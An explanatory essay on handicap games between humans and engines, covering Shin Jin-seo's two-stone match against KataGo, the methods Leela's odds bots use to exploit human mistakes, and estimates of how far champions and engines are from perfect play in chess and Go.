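The match terms also favored Shin beyond the two-stone handicap. According to 이 (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* ("'Human beats AI'"), he had five hours for each game plus a final overtime period of 30 seconds, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. Shin earned 250 million won in total, made up of 50 million per game plus bonuses for his wins, and a Genesis G90 car for winning at least two games.

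Shin chose the handicap himself. He told the *Busan Ilbo* (2026), a newspaper in his home city, that the challenge felt like a wall at first but he became more confident as he prepared. The Go teacher Efimenko (2026), in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, writes that the stones and the extra time were meant to make the chances roughly equal. However, the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that most people in the Go world would have considered a single win a success.

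| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points lost from the head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 17 | 245 | Shin resigned | – |
| 2 | July 19 | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 | about 14 |
| 3 | July 21 | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 | about 7 |

The last column assumes that Shin started 18.5 points ahead. Other estimates of his lead range from 17 to 19 points. White's komi was only half a point.

### Game 1: too cautious, then too bold

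KataGo's second stone, the third move of the game, approached a corner from unusually far away and high up. Nate Morse told Lantz that Shin took this as a sign that the engine was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best moves. Shin responded by playing too defensively. When KataGo's later moves forced him to be more active, he felt he had to make up for his earlier caution, so he invaded the center and started a fight. Morse says that a person who gets into a fight with a top engine has usually already lost without knowing it.

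Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子* ("Shin Jin-seo loses to KataGo with two stones"). He later called it the hardest of the three games. It shows that cautious play alone doesn't protect a lead, since Shin tried to play safe and still ended up in the kind of position he most needed to avoid.

### Game 2: a corner filled from memory

Two days later, Shin used a long, complicated corner sequence called the "flying knife". 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) ("Korea's Shin Jin-seo defeats KataGo") explains that he aimed to use up as much of the board as possible in the opening, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

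The sequence normally favors the player who reads the complications better, and professionals still make mistakes in it. But Shin had memorized the correct replies, which he had learned from KataGo itself. KataGo calculates its moves during the game and does not account for an opponent's preparation. It therefore entered a fight that would have been very hard for someone seeing it for the first time, and gained nothing from it.

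The middle of the game was much harder. KataGo counterattacked, and Shin said afterwards that he thought at one point that he would lose. He calmed down, found the right move and played the endgame without a serious error. Morse says no one had survived a fight like this against a top engine before. He also thinks KataGo made some doubtful moves in the fight, because people running the program at home with more computation found different ones.

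The game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes. Shin became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game at two stones, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* ("'Humanity's representative' overcomes AI with two stones") (천, 2026). The game was 290 moves long according to Korean reports, but 299 according to the Chinese newspaper.

### Game 3: paying for simplicity

In the last game, KataGo began with a different corner opening, and Shin answered it solidly. He avoided large fights and built a strong position across the top and center, which he turned into territory after an attack that began on move 80. The game lasted about three hours and 20 minutes. Shin said, apparently about this game, that he felt sure of winning before move 100 because he didn't expect the territories to change much.

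Shin won by 11.5 points, so he had lost only about seven points of his lead. Morse believes he gave up most of these on purpose. Shin often chose a slightly worse move that settled part of the board, because this left fewer chances to make a big mistake later. But a human player also loses points by accident, and has to keep enough of the lead to cover those losses.

Shin made 110 moves in this game, with a net loss of about 0.06 points per move. KataGo needed to gain about 0.17 points per move to catch up. In game 2, Shin lost about 0.10 per move and KataGo needed 0.13, so that game was much closer than a 4.5-point margin might suggest to a beginner. These figures depend on the value of the two stones. If it is 21.5 points, antti's higher estimate, Shin's net loss in game 3 was about ten points.

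With a much smaller handicap, Shin would probably have lost more points. He could simplify because he was 18 points ahead, but with a lead of seven points he would have had to contest positions that he could otherwise give away. This is a good reason to doubt an argument that Morse mentions but doesn't believe, which is that a player who loses only seven points in a game should be able to hold KataGo by taking Black without komi, because moving first is worth about seven points. Shin says that people still can't hold out against an engine in an even game.

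### Earlier games at two stones

FineArt, made by the Chinese company Tencent, plays its two-stone games on the Fox Go server. Morse estimates that it wins slightly more than 90% of them against typical professionals and slightly less than 90% against the very best. When a professional does win, the margin is usually 0.5 or 1.5 points, and 3.5 points is exceptional. Morse doesn't think anyone has beaten FineArt by 11.5 points. These figures are his impressions as an experienced observer and don't come from a count of the games.

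Lee Sedol had played a serious match of this kind before Shin, although Morse also says that nobody had. For his retirement match in December 2019, Lee played three games against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN. He won the first game with two stones after HanDol blundered, lost the second, which was even, and lost the third with two stones again. The two handicap games are little evidence of how often he would have won, especially as he won one of them because of an error that a stronger program would be unlikely to make.

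Shin himself had lost to HanDol in January 2019, when he was 18. Aju News quotes him as saying that players of his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked at it, and that there was "a big difference in judgment". Morse makes a similar point about the 2026 match. He thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading (working out a sequence of moves in advance), but that KataGo was far better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. An 18-point lead helps with this weakness, because the player who is ahead can often choose a position that is easy to judge over one that may be better.

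### Why Shin did better than FineArt's opponents

Shin is much stronger than most professionals, but he also played under different time limits from FineArt's opponents, who get a minute per move. His average thinking time wasn't much higher than theirs. If KataGo used its full 20 seconds on every move, Shin spent about a minute and a half per move in game 3 and slightly more in game 2. But he could play the easy moves quickly and spend many minutes on a difficult one, which a fixed limit of one minute doesn't allow.

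He also had more reason to prepare than most players in the online games, who have little at stake and may be experimenting. KataGo is free, so professionals can practice against it and study its responses at home.

KataGo may also have been playing below its full strength as a handicap-giver. Its handicap mode favors aggressive moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse believes that the organizers turned it down for this match, and that KataGo might have won game 2 with the mode on. The strange opening move in game 1 is evidence against this. Morse at first took it as proof that the mode was on, because KataGo would almost never play such a move otherwise. The engine's choices are slightly random, so the move is possible without the mode, but he has no good explanation for it.

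The organizers also stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns. This matters a good deal when the opponent thinks for hours, because the engine could otherwise use most of that time. Morse says the sponsors hope to hold a match every year and may let KataGo calculate during its opponent's turns next time, with its handicap mode on and the handicap still at two stones. After the match, Shin said he would like to try again from a worse starting position, according to 이데일리's *"AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) ("'I played my own Go rather than imitate AI'").

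### What three games can show

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, about the same as a typical professional's against FineArt, he would have had only about a 3% chance of winning at least two games out of three. At 15% per game, that chance would have been 6%. The match is therefore fairly good evidence that, under these conditions, Shin's chances were better than professionals' chances in the online games.

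Shin's two wins in three games give only a rough estimate of his strength against KataGo with two stones. At the 95% confidence level, they are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. With the stones, Shin could have been anywhere from 390 rating points weaker than KataGo to 830 points stronger.

Even this calculation assumes that the three games were separate tests of the same ability, which they weren't. Shin changed his approach after the first game, so his chances were probably better in the second and third. The size of his last win also suggests that he wasn't lucky in a close finish. FineArt's record suggests lower chances, since it would be surprising if the best professional went from winning one game in ten to winning nearly all of them. A reasonable guess is that Shin would win between 30% and 80% of games on the same terms, though different engine settings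 could easily change that range.

The win percentages shown on screen during the games come from games that KataGo plays against itself, in which a side with an 18-point lead almost never loses, so they are not a reliable measure of Shin's chances. KataGo gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of game 3, and the figure never fell below that. But KataGo had been just as far behind at the start of game 1, which it won, and FineArt wins nine games in ten from the same kind of position.

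If Shin and KataGo are about even at two stones, earlier estimates of a stone's value give a rough idea of the gap between them. At 300 to 520 Elo points per move, Black's lead of one and a half moves is worth about 450 to 780 points. KataGo would then score between 93% and 99% in even games, which fits Shin's view of his chances.

### The comparison with chess

Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura at chess after starting without a rook, while KataGo lost to Shin after giving him two stones, the smallest stone handicap. But Nakamura was playing blitz and Shin had five hours, so these results may exaggerate how much larger a handicap chess engines can overcome.

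The closest chess equivalent would be a match at knight odds between Leela and one of the world's best players, with hours for each game. Nobody has played one, but Joel Benjamin's narrow win and the estimated break-even rating of 2,600 suggest that the human would win, as Shin did in Go. Results in faster games also look similar. Leela scored 87.5% against Nakamura at knight odds in blitz, close to FineArt's 90% or so at two stones.

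The engines had different preparation, so the results don't show that a knight is worth the same as two stones, or that the two games favor the stronger player equally. Komodo lost heavily to a grandmaster at knight odds, while Leela, trained to play a piece down, easily beat another of about the same strength under the same rules and time control. If KataGo played without its handicap mode, its match against Shin may be more comparable to Komodo's than to Leela's.

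Draws also complicate the comparison, because KataGo could not draw and had to make up its entire deficit to avoid losing. Rating points are the only common unit for the two handicaps, and rating estimates for players this strong are too uncertain to show which handicap is larger. A fair test would train each engine for its handicap, give its opponent several hours per game, and increase the handicap until the score was even.

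## How engines win from behind: playing for the opponent's mistakes

Perfect play gives no guidance in a lost position, because every move loses against a flawless opponent. A chess player who starts without a queen is almost certainly lost from the first move, so by this standard, giving up a rook as well would be no worse than any other move.

To win from behind, a player needs some idea of how the opponent is likely to go wrong. Suppose a player without a queen has two plans, each of which leaves the opponent with ten decisions. The first plan trades pieces, and the opponent gets each decision right 99% of the time. The second keeps the pieces on the board, and the opponent gets each decision right 93% of the time. If a single mistake loses the advantage, the opponent keeps it 90% of the time under the first plan but only 48% under the second. The second plan is therefore about five times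 as likely to work, but analysis that assumes perfect play would rate the two equally, because both lose to a flawless opponent.

Playing for an opponent's mistakes makes a player exploitable. The Lichess post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances for each option, can't be exploited but scores only 50% on average against everyone, including an opponent who always throws rock. Always throwing paper would beat that opponent every time, until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors.

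Real engines aren't perfect, but those that choose moves by their estimated chance of winning have a milder form of the same problem. As Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, point out, good and bad moves look almost the same to such an engine when its chance of winning is close to zero. Their program for 9×9 Go estimates how its chances would change if it had x bonus points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x))).

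Here α is the expected lead in points and β measures how certain that lead is. When the program is far behind, it can compare moves as if it had enough bonus points to make the game close. This helped it recover from severe disadvantages against weaker opponents, even though it had no information about their typical mistakes.

### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal's chess experiment shows how an ordinary engine does from behind. The blogger had a Lichess rapid rating of 1,600, which an online calculator converted to about 1,100 on the FIDE scale. The opponent was Stockfish 14 at the highest level Lichess offers, with one second of calculation per move.

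| Stockfish starts without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | about half the games won |
| Rook | about 20 losses before the first draw, and 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | no wins in a few games |

Stockfish did worse without its queen than its rating would suggest. On Labelle's curve for the value of a pawn, a player rated about 2,300 should break even when giving nine pawns' worth of material to someone rated 1,100. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of about 3,550, yet it lost nine games out of ten. However, the break-even rating rises to about 3,200 if titotal's true rating was 1,300 rather than 1,100. titotal also doesn't mention a time limit, and unlimited time would have helped the human.

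titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine at rook odds, because a person can deliberately set traps that an amateur will find difficult. Readers made similar objections. A later LessWrong review of titotal's essay separates two of them. One is that Stockfish had never trained on positions where it starts without a queen, so its judgment of them may be poor. The other is that Stockfish looks for the best move against strong replies and makes no attempt to exploit a weaker player. The reviewer expected the second problem to matter more. The developers of the Leela odds bots have since worked on both.

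### Contempt

Engines' first method of playing for mistakes was contempt, which evaluates positions as if the opponent were weaker. Leela Chess Zero's neural network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting that adjusts these estimates for the players' ratings. If Leela is much stronger than its opponent, the setting favors positions where the result is still open over those where it is nearly settled, so the engine tends to avoid simple positions. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* gives an example from ordinary chess, in which the user sets the opponent's rating 400 points lower and the engine suggests sharper openings.

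The first knight-odds bot used ratings of 3,300 for itself and 2,800 for its opponent, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023). It also chose its first six moves partly at random, so that people couldn't play the same opening every time.

Contempt changes how Leela evaluates positions, but not the network's initial estimate of which moves are worth searching. Leela still searches for the opponent's best replies, including tactics that a person of the stated rating would miss.

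The developers also found that Leela played poorly without a bishop, even though it played reasonably well without a rook and a knight, which is a larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that when bishops were missing, the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses. This made the LessWrong reviewer take the first objection more seriously, since unfamiliar positions can evidently confuse an engine even when the handicap is modest.

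### Training against imitation humans

In 2024 volunteers began training networks for particular handicaps. They needed far more games than people could play, so they used engines that imitate people. The best known is Maia. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* presents it as a way to study human play and its predictable mistakes, using the Lichess database of games.

In the training games, a Leela network plays without a piece against one of these imitations. The two never swap colors, so the network learns how to play one color with a missing piece and how a person is likely to play the other color with the extra piece. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. The volunteers started from strong existing networks because starting from scratch would have taken millions of games.

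The new networks could choose reasonable moves after searching fewer positions, and they played much better when several pieces were missing. This training addresses both of the reviewer's objections, so its success doesn't show which mattered more.

It also taught Leela to play in ways that look wrong by normal standards. Leela will retreat a knight to avoid a trade even when the retreat worsens its position, and it chooses pawn structures that few people have experience with. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish these moves.

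### Search-contempt

The third method changes how Leela looks ahead. Leela builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each branch, it mostly explores the moves that have worked best so far for the player whose turn it is. The longer the search runs, the better the opponent's expected replies become. This is useful in an even game, but in a handicap game Leela finds the answers to its own traps and abandons the traps, even if no human opponent would have found the answers.

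As a result, Leela's developers had to stop the search early. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) gives the best limits as about 800 positions per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. When Leela searched more positions than this, it played more like an engine in a normal game and got worse at handicap chess.

Joshi's solution treats the two players differently:

1. On Leela's turns, the search works as usual.
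2. On the opponent's turns, it works as usual for the first N visits to a position.
3. After that, the search freezes the proportions in which it has tried the opponent's replies, and picks later replies at random in those proportions.

Each reply's probability is then its share of the first N visits. Suppose N is 40 and the only reply that defeats a trap received 6 of those visits. An ordinary search would gradually shift almost all its visits to that reply and score the trap as a failure. With search-contempt, the simulated opponent plays that reply only 15% of the time, however long the search runs. Leela can therefore search its own moves for longer without making the simulated opponent stronger.

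Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as scores, search-contempt added about 160 rating points at 800 positions and nearly 450 at 20,000. The bots gained about 150 points against people online. The comparison also helps separate the two objections to titotal's experiment, because it changes the assumption about the opponent's replies but not the training, and that assumption clearly matters a great deal.

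Leela sometimes relies on a person to miss something obvious, but the person sees it. In Restrepo's forum thread, Kaufman explains that the queen-odds bot limits its opponent to 40 positions, and that this probably causes its occasional one-move blunders. Later versions use part of the search to check for these blunders. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bots now also search more positions once they are no longer objectively lost.

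### How much the methods added

The table shows the approximate rating a person needed to break even at queen odds. The Stockfish figure is calculated from titotal's ten games.

| Engine | Date | Break-even Lichess rating | Time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 2023 | about 1,200 | not stated |
| Leela with contempt | early 2024 | about 1,800 | rapid |
| Leela with an odds-trained network | Dec 2024 | 2,000 to 2,700 | various |
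| Leela with search-contempt, playing White | Mar–Apr 2025 | 2,767 | 3+2 blitz |
| Leela with search-contempt, playing Black | Mar–Apr 2025 | 2,607 | 3+2 blitz |

The early 2024 figure comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Leela improved by less than the almost 1,000 points that the figures suggest it gained by spring 2025, because the later figures are for faster games, which favor the engine.

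Kaufman's April 2025 estimate for ten-minute games, a FIDE rating of 2,150 to 2,200, allows a fairer comparison. The 2024 update equates a Lichess rapid rating of 2,800 with a FIDE rating of 2,630. If the same 170-point difference applies at lower ratings, Leela's 1,800 in early 2024 was about 1,630 FIDE, and Leela gained between 500 and 600 points at similar speeds in little more than a year.

Most of the gain probably came from better predictions of human mistakes, though some may have come from better hardware and settings. With ordinary search, more computing power would have helped little, because the bot already got worse if it searched more than about 800 positions.

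### KataGo's handicap training

KataGo learned to give handicaps by playing itself, without studying people. In *KataGo new run*, the engine's developer, lightvector, describes a small share of training games in which one side searches more positions than the other but starts with a disadvantage of either handicap stones or a large number of points. The network plays both sides and receives an extra input indicating which side it is on.

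During training, the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would predict, and the effect is larger in messy positions. The network therefore learns to complicate the game when it is the stronger side, and to play solidly and keep the position simple when it is the weaker one. Both sides always play to win, and the weaker side never makes bad moves on purpose.

The training led KataGo to stop invading all four corners at the start of games with many handicap stones, although it still tended to invade this way in even games. lightvector guessed that these invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

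KataGo's developer considers this a relatively minor form of adaptation. The stronger side gets at most eight times as much search. Both sides share a network, so if the stronger side discovers a trick that works too well, the weaker side soon learns to avoid it. KataGo therefore learns general ways to use extra search, but nothing about mistakes that only people make. Its developer believes that top amateurs and professionals are better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo would beat them in an even game. He would build a strong handicap bot for Go by first training a model of how people play on the millions of human games available online. This is much closer to what Leela's volunteers did.

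### What the player with the advantage can do

Trading pieces is the standard defense in chess. Against Stockfish without its queen, titotal began with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides had traded their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Giving back a pawn or two to get such trades often helps, since Leela avoids them when it can. In the slow rook-odds games in Jerusalem, all five human winners simplified into winning endgames.

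People already tend to simplify in normal chess. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 games between top engines. It measured tension by how densely pieces were connected to the pieces they attacked or defended and the empty squares they controlled. Tension reached a higher peak in the grandmaster games but fell faster afterwards, because people traded pieces and settled conflicts sooner than engines did. Human games with longer time controls had more total tension, which suggests that people can handle more complications when they have time to think. This fits the better results people get against Leela in slow games.

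Closing the position is less reliable. Blocked pawns reduce the number of traps, which is enough for a player who wants a draw. But they also make it harder to win, and a player with an extra queen usually wants to win. In the 2026 challenge where Leela gave a queen for a knight, the bot often played for closed positions itself, according to Leela Chess Zero. Its opponents then had to give back material to make progress, and often failed to win endgames even when they were about a piece ahead.

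In Go, the player with the handicap stones can give up a few points to settle part of the board, as Shin Jin-seo did in his last game against KataGo. lightvector expected KataGo's weaker side to do this when keeping every point would require a risky fight.

Memorized sequences like Shin's work because engines can be predictable, and studying their habits can reveal broader weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes systematic blind spots in KataGo that researchers found by training programs to attack it. Leela's opponents learn its habits more slowly, through repeated play. After about 1,400 games against the queen-odds bot, one regular had won only around 20%, but had become much better at avoiding its stalemate tricks, which save a draw by leaving a player with no legal move.

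Leela learned from imitations of human play in general, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could also analyze one player's past games to predict that person's mistakes more accurately. Currently, a player who faces the same bot many times has an advantage because only the person learns between games.

### What this means for the depth hypothesis

Between early 2024 and spring 2025, the rating of the strongest opponent to whom Leela could give a queen in a ten-minute game rose by 500 to 600 points, or about three 75% steps. The rules of chess and the number of steps between a beginner and the world champion stayed the same over that period. The effect of a handicap therefore depends on how the stronger side plays, as well as on the game and the strength of the player who receives it. Two engines with the same rating in even games can differ by hundreds of points when they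 start without a queen.

Searching more positions normally makes an engine stronger, but Joshi found that with ordinary search it made Leela worse at queen odds beyond a certain point. An engine can therefore get better at even games while getting less able to overcome a handicap. This counts against the explanation that chess is simply deeper than people thought and the odds bots are just better at ordinary chess.

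A game's depth still limits what exploitative play can achieve, because the opponent must be able to make mistakes. No model of human psychology will help an engine beat someone who knows how to draw at tic-tac-toe. Even grandmasters have plenty of room for error in chess, but the early bots took little advantage of it.

Leela's developers had unusually good information about those errors. They could generate hundreds of thousands of games against programs that had learned to imitate people from human games, then test each new version of Leela online. A stronger player would have much less to learn from in a single contest against an opponent with no record of past play.

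## How far the best players are from perfect play

The largest handicap that anyone could give a world champion depends partly on how far the champion is from perfect play. In chess and Go, nobody knows how far that is, because nobody has solved either game. Checkers has been solved from its starting position, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *The Game Is Not over Yet*, report that Go has been solved on boards of up to 30 intersections. A full board has 361 intersections and about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many for any computer to work through. Chess players have complete databases of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces, but a game starts with 32.

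The best engines are not perfect. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when a strong engine plays itself, White wins some games and Black wins others, whereas two perfect players would get the same result every time. To estimate how far the best players are from perfect play, researchers use the size of players' mistakes, the share of draws between engines, and tests on endings where the right answer is known.

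### Extrapolating from mistakes in chess

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who develops tests for cheating in chess, rates players by the quality of their moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, which he wrote with Haworth, introduced the method. A strong engine evaluates each position, and a player's error is the difference in value between the move the engine rates highest and the move the player chose. The average error falls steadily as ratings rise, and extending that trend to zero error gives an estimated rating for perfect play.

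*A Strange Horizon* (Regan, 2019) estimates the rating of perfect chess play by extending the relationship between rating and error to the point of zero error. It uses more than 10 million moves by players rated from 1,000 to 2,800. A straight line fitted the data very well and reached zero error just below 3,300, but that can't be the rating of perfect play because the best engines were already rated above 3,400. A slightly curved line reached zero error at about 3,500, roughly level with the best engines of the time.

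Regan also counted how often players chose the engine's top choice of move, which ranges from about 35% of the time for novices to 60% for world champions. The curve fitted to these figures peaked at a rating of 3,000, with just under 75% agreement, and then fell. It would have given a player who always agreed with the engine a rating of only about 1,950, the level of a good amateur. Complete agreement is a poor definition of perfection, since the top engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time.

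Newer data haven't settled the matter. In the University at Buffalo lecture notes *Elo and "Objective" Metrics* (2025), Regan favors a straight line, partly because FIDE has since raised weaker players' ratings, which had been too low. But straight lines give the lowest estimates. For games from the second half of 2024, the line reached zero error at a rating of 3,193, hundreds of points below the best engines.

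The cause is probably the engine that evaluates the moves. To get through so many games, Regan limits its search, which reduces its strength to about 3,100 or 3,200. When a stronger player finds a better move than the engine's first choice, the method can count it as an error. Regan therefore distrusts any estimate above 3,100 that rests on these data alone. The method works well for people, but near the top of the rating scale its results reflect the engine's limits more than the quality of play.

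### Draws and the ceiling on chess ratings

Regan also estimates the ceiling without using error rates, by assuming that Stockfish 17, given about two hours per game, could score at least 25% against any opponent. By the Elo formula, no player could then be more than about 200 points stronger. This puts the ceiling in the 3,800s, and Regan suggests 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. He considers the assumption plausible as long as the engine varies its moves a little. Otherwise, an opponent who knew the program could steer it into positions it always misplays.

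Most experts believe that chess is a draw with correct play. If so, a perfect player can't force a win against someone who avoids decisive mistakes, and Stockfish would need to draw only half its games to score 25% against a perfect opponent. The table shows the rating gap between a perfect player and one who draws some of their games and loses the rest.

| Games drawn | Score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
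| 2% | 1% | 798 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 3 |

A player who improves from drawing 2% of these games to drawing half of them gains about 600 rating points. Eliminating every remaining loss adds only another 191, however much more skill that takes. The same compression affects matches between engines. Regan notes in *Truth from Zero* (2017) that AlphaZero's 64–36 win over Stockfish looked crushing but corresponded to a gap of only 100 points.

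Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the ceiling at about 4,000 Elo for this reason, but doesn't explain how he chose the number. A reader, jbuczyna, replied that he had extrapolated the rising share of draws in engine games around 2010 and got 3,800, but that 3,700 now seemed more accurate. In the forum thread *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a contributor repeats a report that one powerful machine had lost only two of 75,000 online games. Its opponents were fallible too, so this record doesn't show how often a perfect player would beat it.

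The next table sets these estimates beside the ratings of actual players. The 2015 figures come from Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015).

| Player or method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Magnus Carlsen, 2015 | 2,850 |
| Best engines, 2015 | above 3,200 |
| Best engines, early 2019 | above 3,500 |
| Stockfish 17, 2025 (implied by Regan's ceiling) | 3,600s |
| Perfect play, straight line to zero error | 3,200 to 3,300 |
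| Perfect play, curved line to zero error | about 3,500 |
| Perfect play, from draw rates | 3,700 to 3,800 |
| Perfect play, if Stockfish 17 can score 25% | 3,800s at most |
| Perfect play, Friedel's estimate | about 4,000 |

Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so their ratings are only loosely comparable with human ones. Regan's range of 3,500 to 4,000 would put perfect play 650 to 1,150 points above a champion rated 2,850. That is three to six 75% steps, compared with about 15 from beginner to champion. Most of the skill in chess therefore seems to lie within the human range, and the best engines are perhaps two steps at most from perfect play.

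### How many stones from God?

Go professionals have long guessed how large a handicap they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. The best-known answer is three stones. hyperpape, in *Human level far below the optimum*, recalls it as a top professional's boast, and another forum member tentatively identifies the professional as Otake Hideo. In *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, a thread started by BobMyers (2005), a contributor quotes a book by Bruce Wilcox in which most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals. One professional in the book would want a fourth stone before betting his life on the game.

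Lee Sedol and Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, were more confident. Both thought a two-stone handicap would be enough against perfect play, according to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*.

BobMyers estimated that a perfect player would be four and a half stones stronger than a professional. He assumed that when professionals review a game, they find a clear win for the loser half the time. Someone who found all those wins during play would score 75% against an otherwise equal opponent, which he valued at one and a half stones. He then tripled that figure to get the perfect player's advantage, but the factor of three was a guess with no evidence behind it. Dave Sigaty, who had watched professional reviews on Japanese television for a year and a half, doubted that reviewers found clear wins nearly that often. He added that the winner could usually have played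 better too.

Engines give a firmer basis for such estimates. Nate Morse told Lantz that he is fairly confident KataGo is within one full stone of perfection, or about 14 points. He thinks the gap may be less than komi, which is about seven or eight points. He bases this on how little separates the top engines when they play each other. For a player of Shin Jin-seo's strength, losing a point with one move is almost a serious mistake. In KataGo's games against itself, a typical error loses closer to a tenth of a point.

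If Shin and KataGo are about even when Shin starts 18.5 points ahead, as their match suggests, and KataGo is 7 to 14 points from perfect play, as Morse estimates, then Shin is roughly 26 to 33 points from perfect play. By KataGo's estimate, three stones are worth between 31 and 35 points, so the old saying may have been close to the truth. The estimate for Shin relies on three games played under terms that favored him, and it assumes that the two gaps can be added together.

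The evidence from engine games is the weakest part. When an engine plays itself, both sides overlook the same mistakes, so those mistakes go unpunished. People can't easily check the moves either. Morse once thought KataGo had missed a clever tactic that arose 50 moves later. The engine's records showed that it had found the tactic and allowed it anyway, because that line was the most complicated way to avoid losing by a point.

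Egri-Nagy and Törmänen tested engines by setting komi to a whole number, which makes draws possible, and guiding each engine through a long, careful game against itself. KataGo could reliably produce draws. Leela Zero, an older engine, had trouble doing so, and KataGo's analysis showed that the score had drifted well away from zero without Leela Zero detecting it. An engine that can't draw against itself isn't perfect, but even KataGo's draws may contain errors that cancel out, which a stronger engine might find.

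### Engines in solved endings

Experts have overestimated programs in this way before. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) gives the example of awari, a game in which players sow seeds around a row of pits. People assumed the two best programs were almost perfect until Romein and Bal solved the game and found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

Solved endings allow the same kind of check in chess. Haque and colleagues tested a 2021 version of Leela Chess Zero on endings with three and four pieces, and on more than 830,000 positions with a queen and rook against a queen. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In the four-piece endings, the fully trained network made 20 to 80 times fewer mistakes than a partly trained one. Letting it search ahead removed most of the remaining mistakes,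 but not all. In one position, it had to simulate 12,000 continuations before it switched to a winning move.

Go has no such databases, because the board fills up instead of emptying. Husna and Müller, at the University of Alberta, used puzzles in which safe stones divide the board into small, separate fights. Their solver works out the exact value of each fight and then the best order to play them in. The 22 original puzzles come from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Playing some of the solutions to the end produced another 126 positions.

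| Positions | KataGo's correct moves without search | With a search of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58% | 74% |
| 22 puzzles adapted for the solver | 62% | 77% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 94% | 98% |

The last group was easier because many of its positions have several winning moves. Even so, when KataGo played the winning side of 120 of them against the solver, it lost 11 games.

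More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 positions to about 100,000, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo failed to find the only winning move even after searching 200,000 positions. It put White's chance of winning at roughly one in three, although White wins with correct play. KataGo also tended to prefer a simple capture to a quieter move worth slightly more.

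These failures are compatible with Morse's estimate, because White's margin is half a point and a single one-point error loses the game. An engine could fail many of these puzzles while staying well within a stone of perfect play. The original puzzles are also deliberately difficult, with many moves of nearly equal value. But they cover only the last stage of the game, where the remaining fights are small and separate. Nobody has an exact solver for the opening and middle game, where most of the 14 points would presumably be lost.

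### Rating points and stones

A Go engine can be within one stone of perfect play and still lose nearly every even game to a perfect player. In the thread with hyperpape's comments, zermelo imagines a player rated more than 1,000 points below perfection to whom a perfect player still couldn't give a one-stone handicap and win. Zermelo would call that player close to perfect.

A small lead is worth more rating points when both players are consistent. Suppose a perfect player beats an engine by seven points on average. If the margin varies with a standard deviation of 13 points, as it roughly does between professionals, the perfect player wins about 70% of the games, a gap of 150 rating points. The forum thread *Strength difference between pros in Light of AI* (2022) cites the same figure for the value of playing without komi. If the standard deviation is only three points, the perfect player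 wins 99% of the games and the gap is about 800 rating points. Nobody knows this standard deviation for KataGo, so its distance from perfect play is much less certain in rating points than in stones.

Ratings from engine games give some idea of how wide the rating scale can be. In Husna and Müller's study, the strong KataGo network was rated about 13,490 and the weak one about 7,100, based on games between versions of the program. The difference of about 6,400 points is more than twice the span from beginner to champion in human chess or Go. Draws are normally impossible in Go, so they don't compress the top of the scale as they do in chess.

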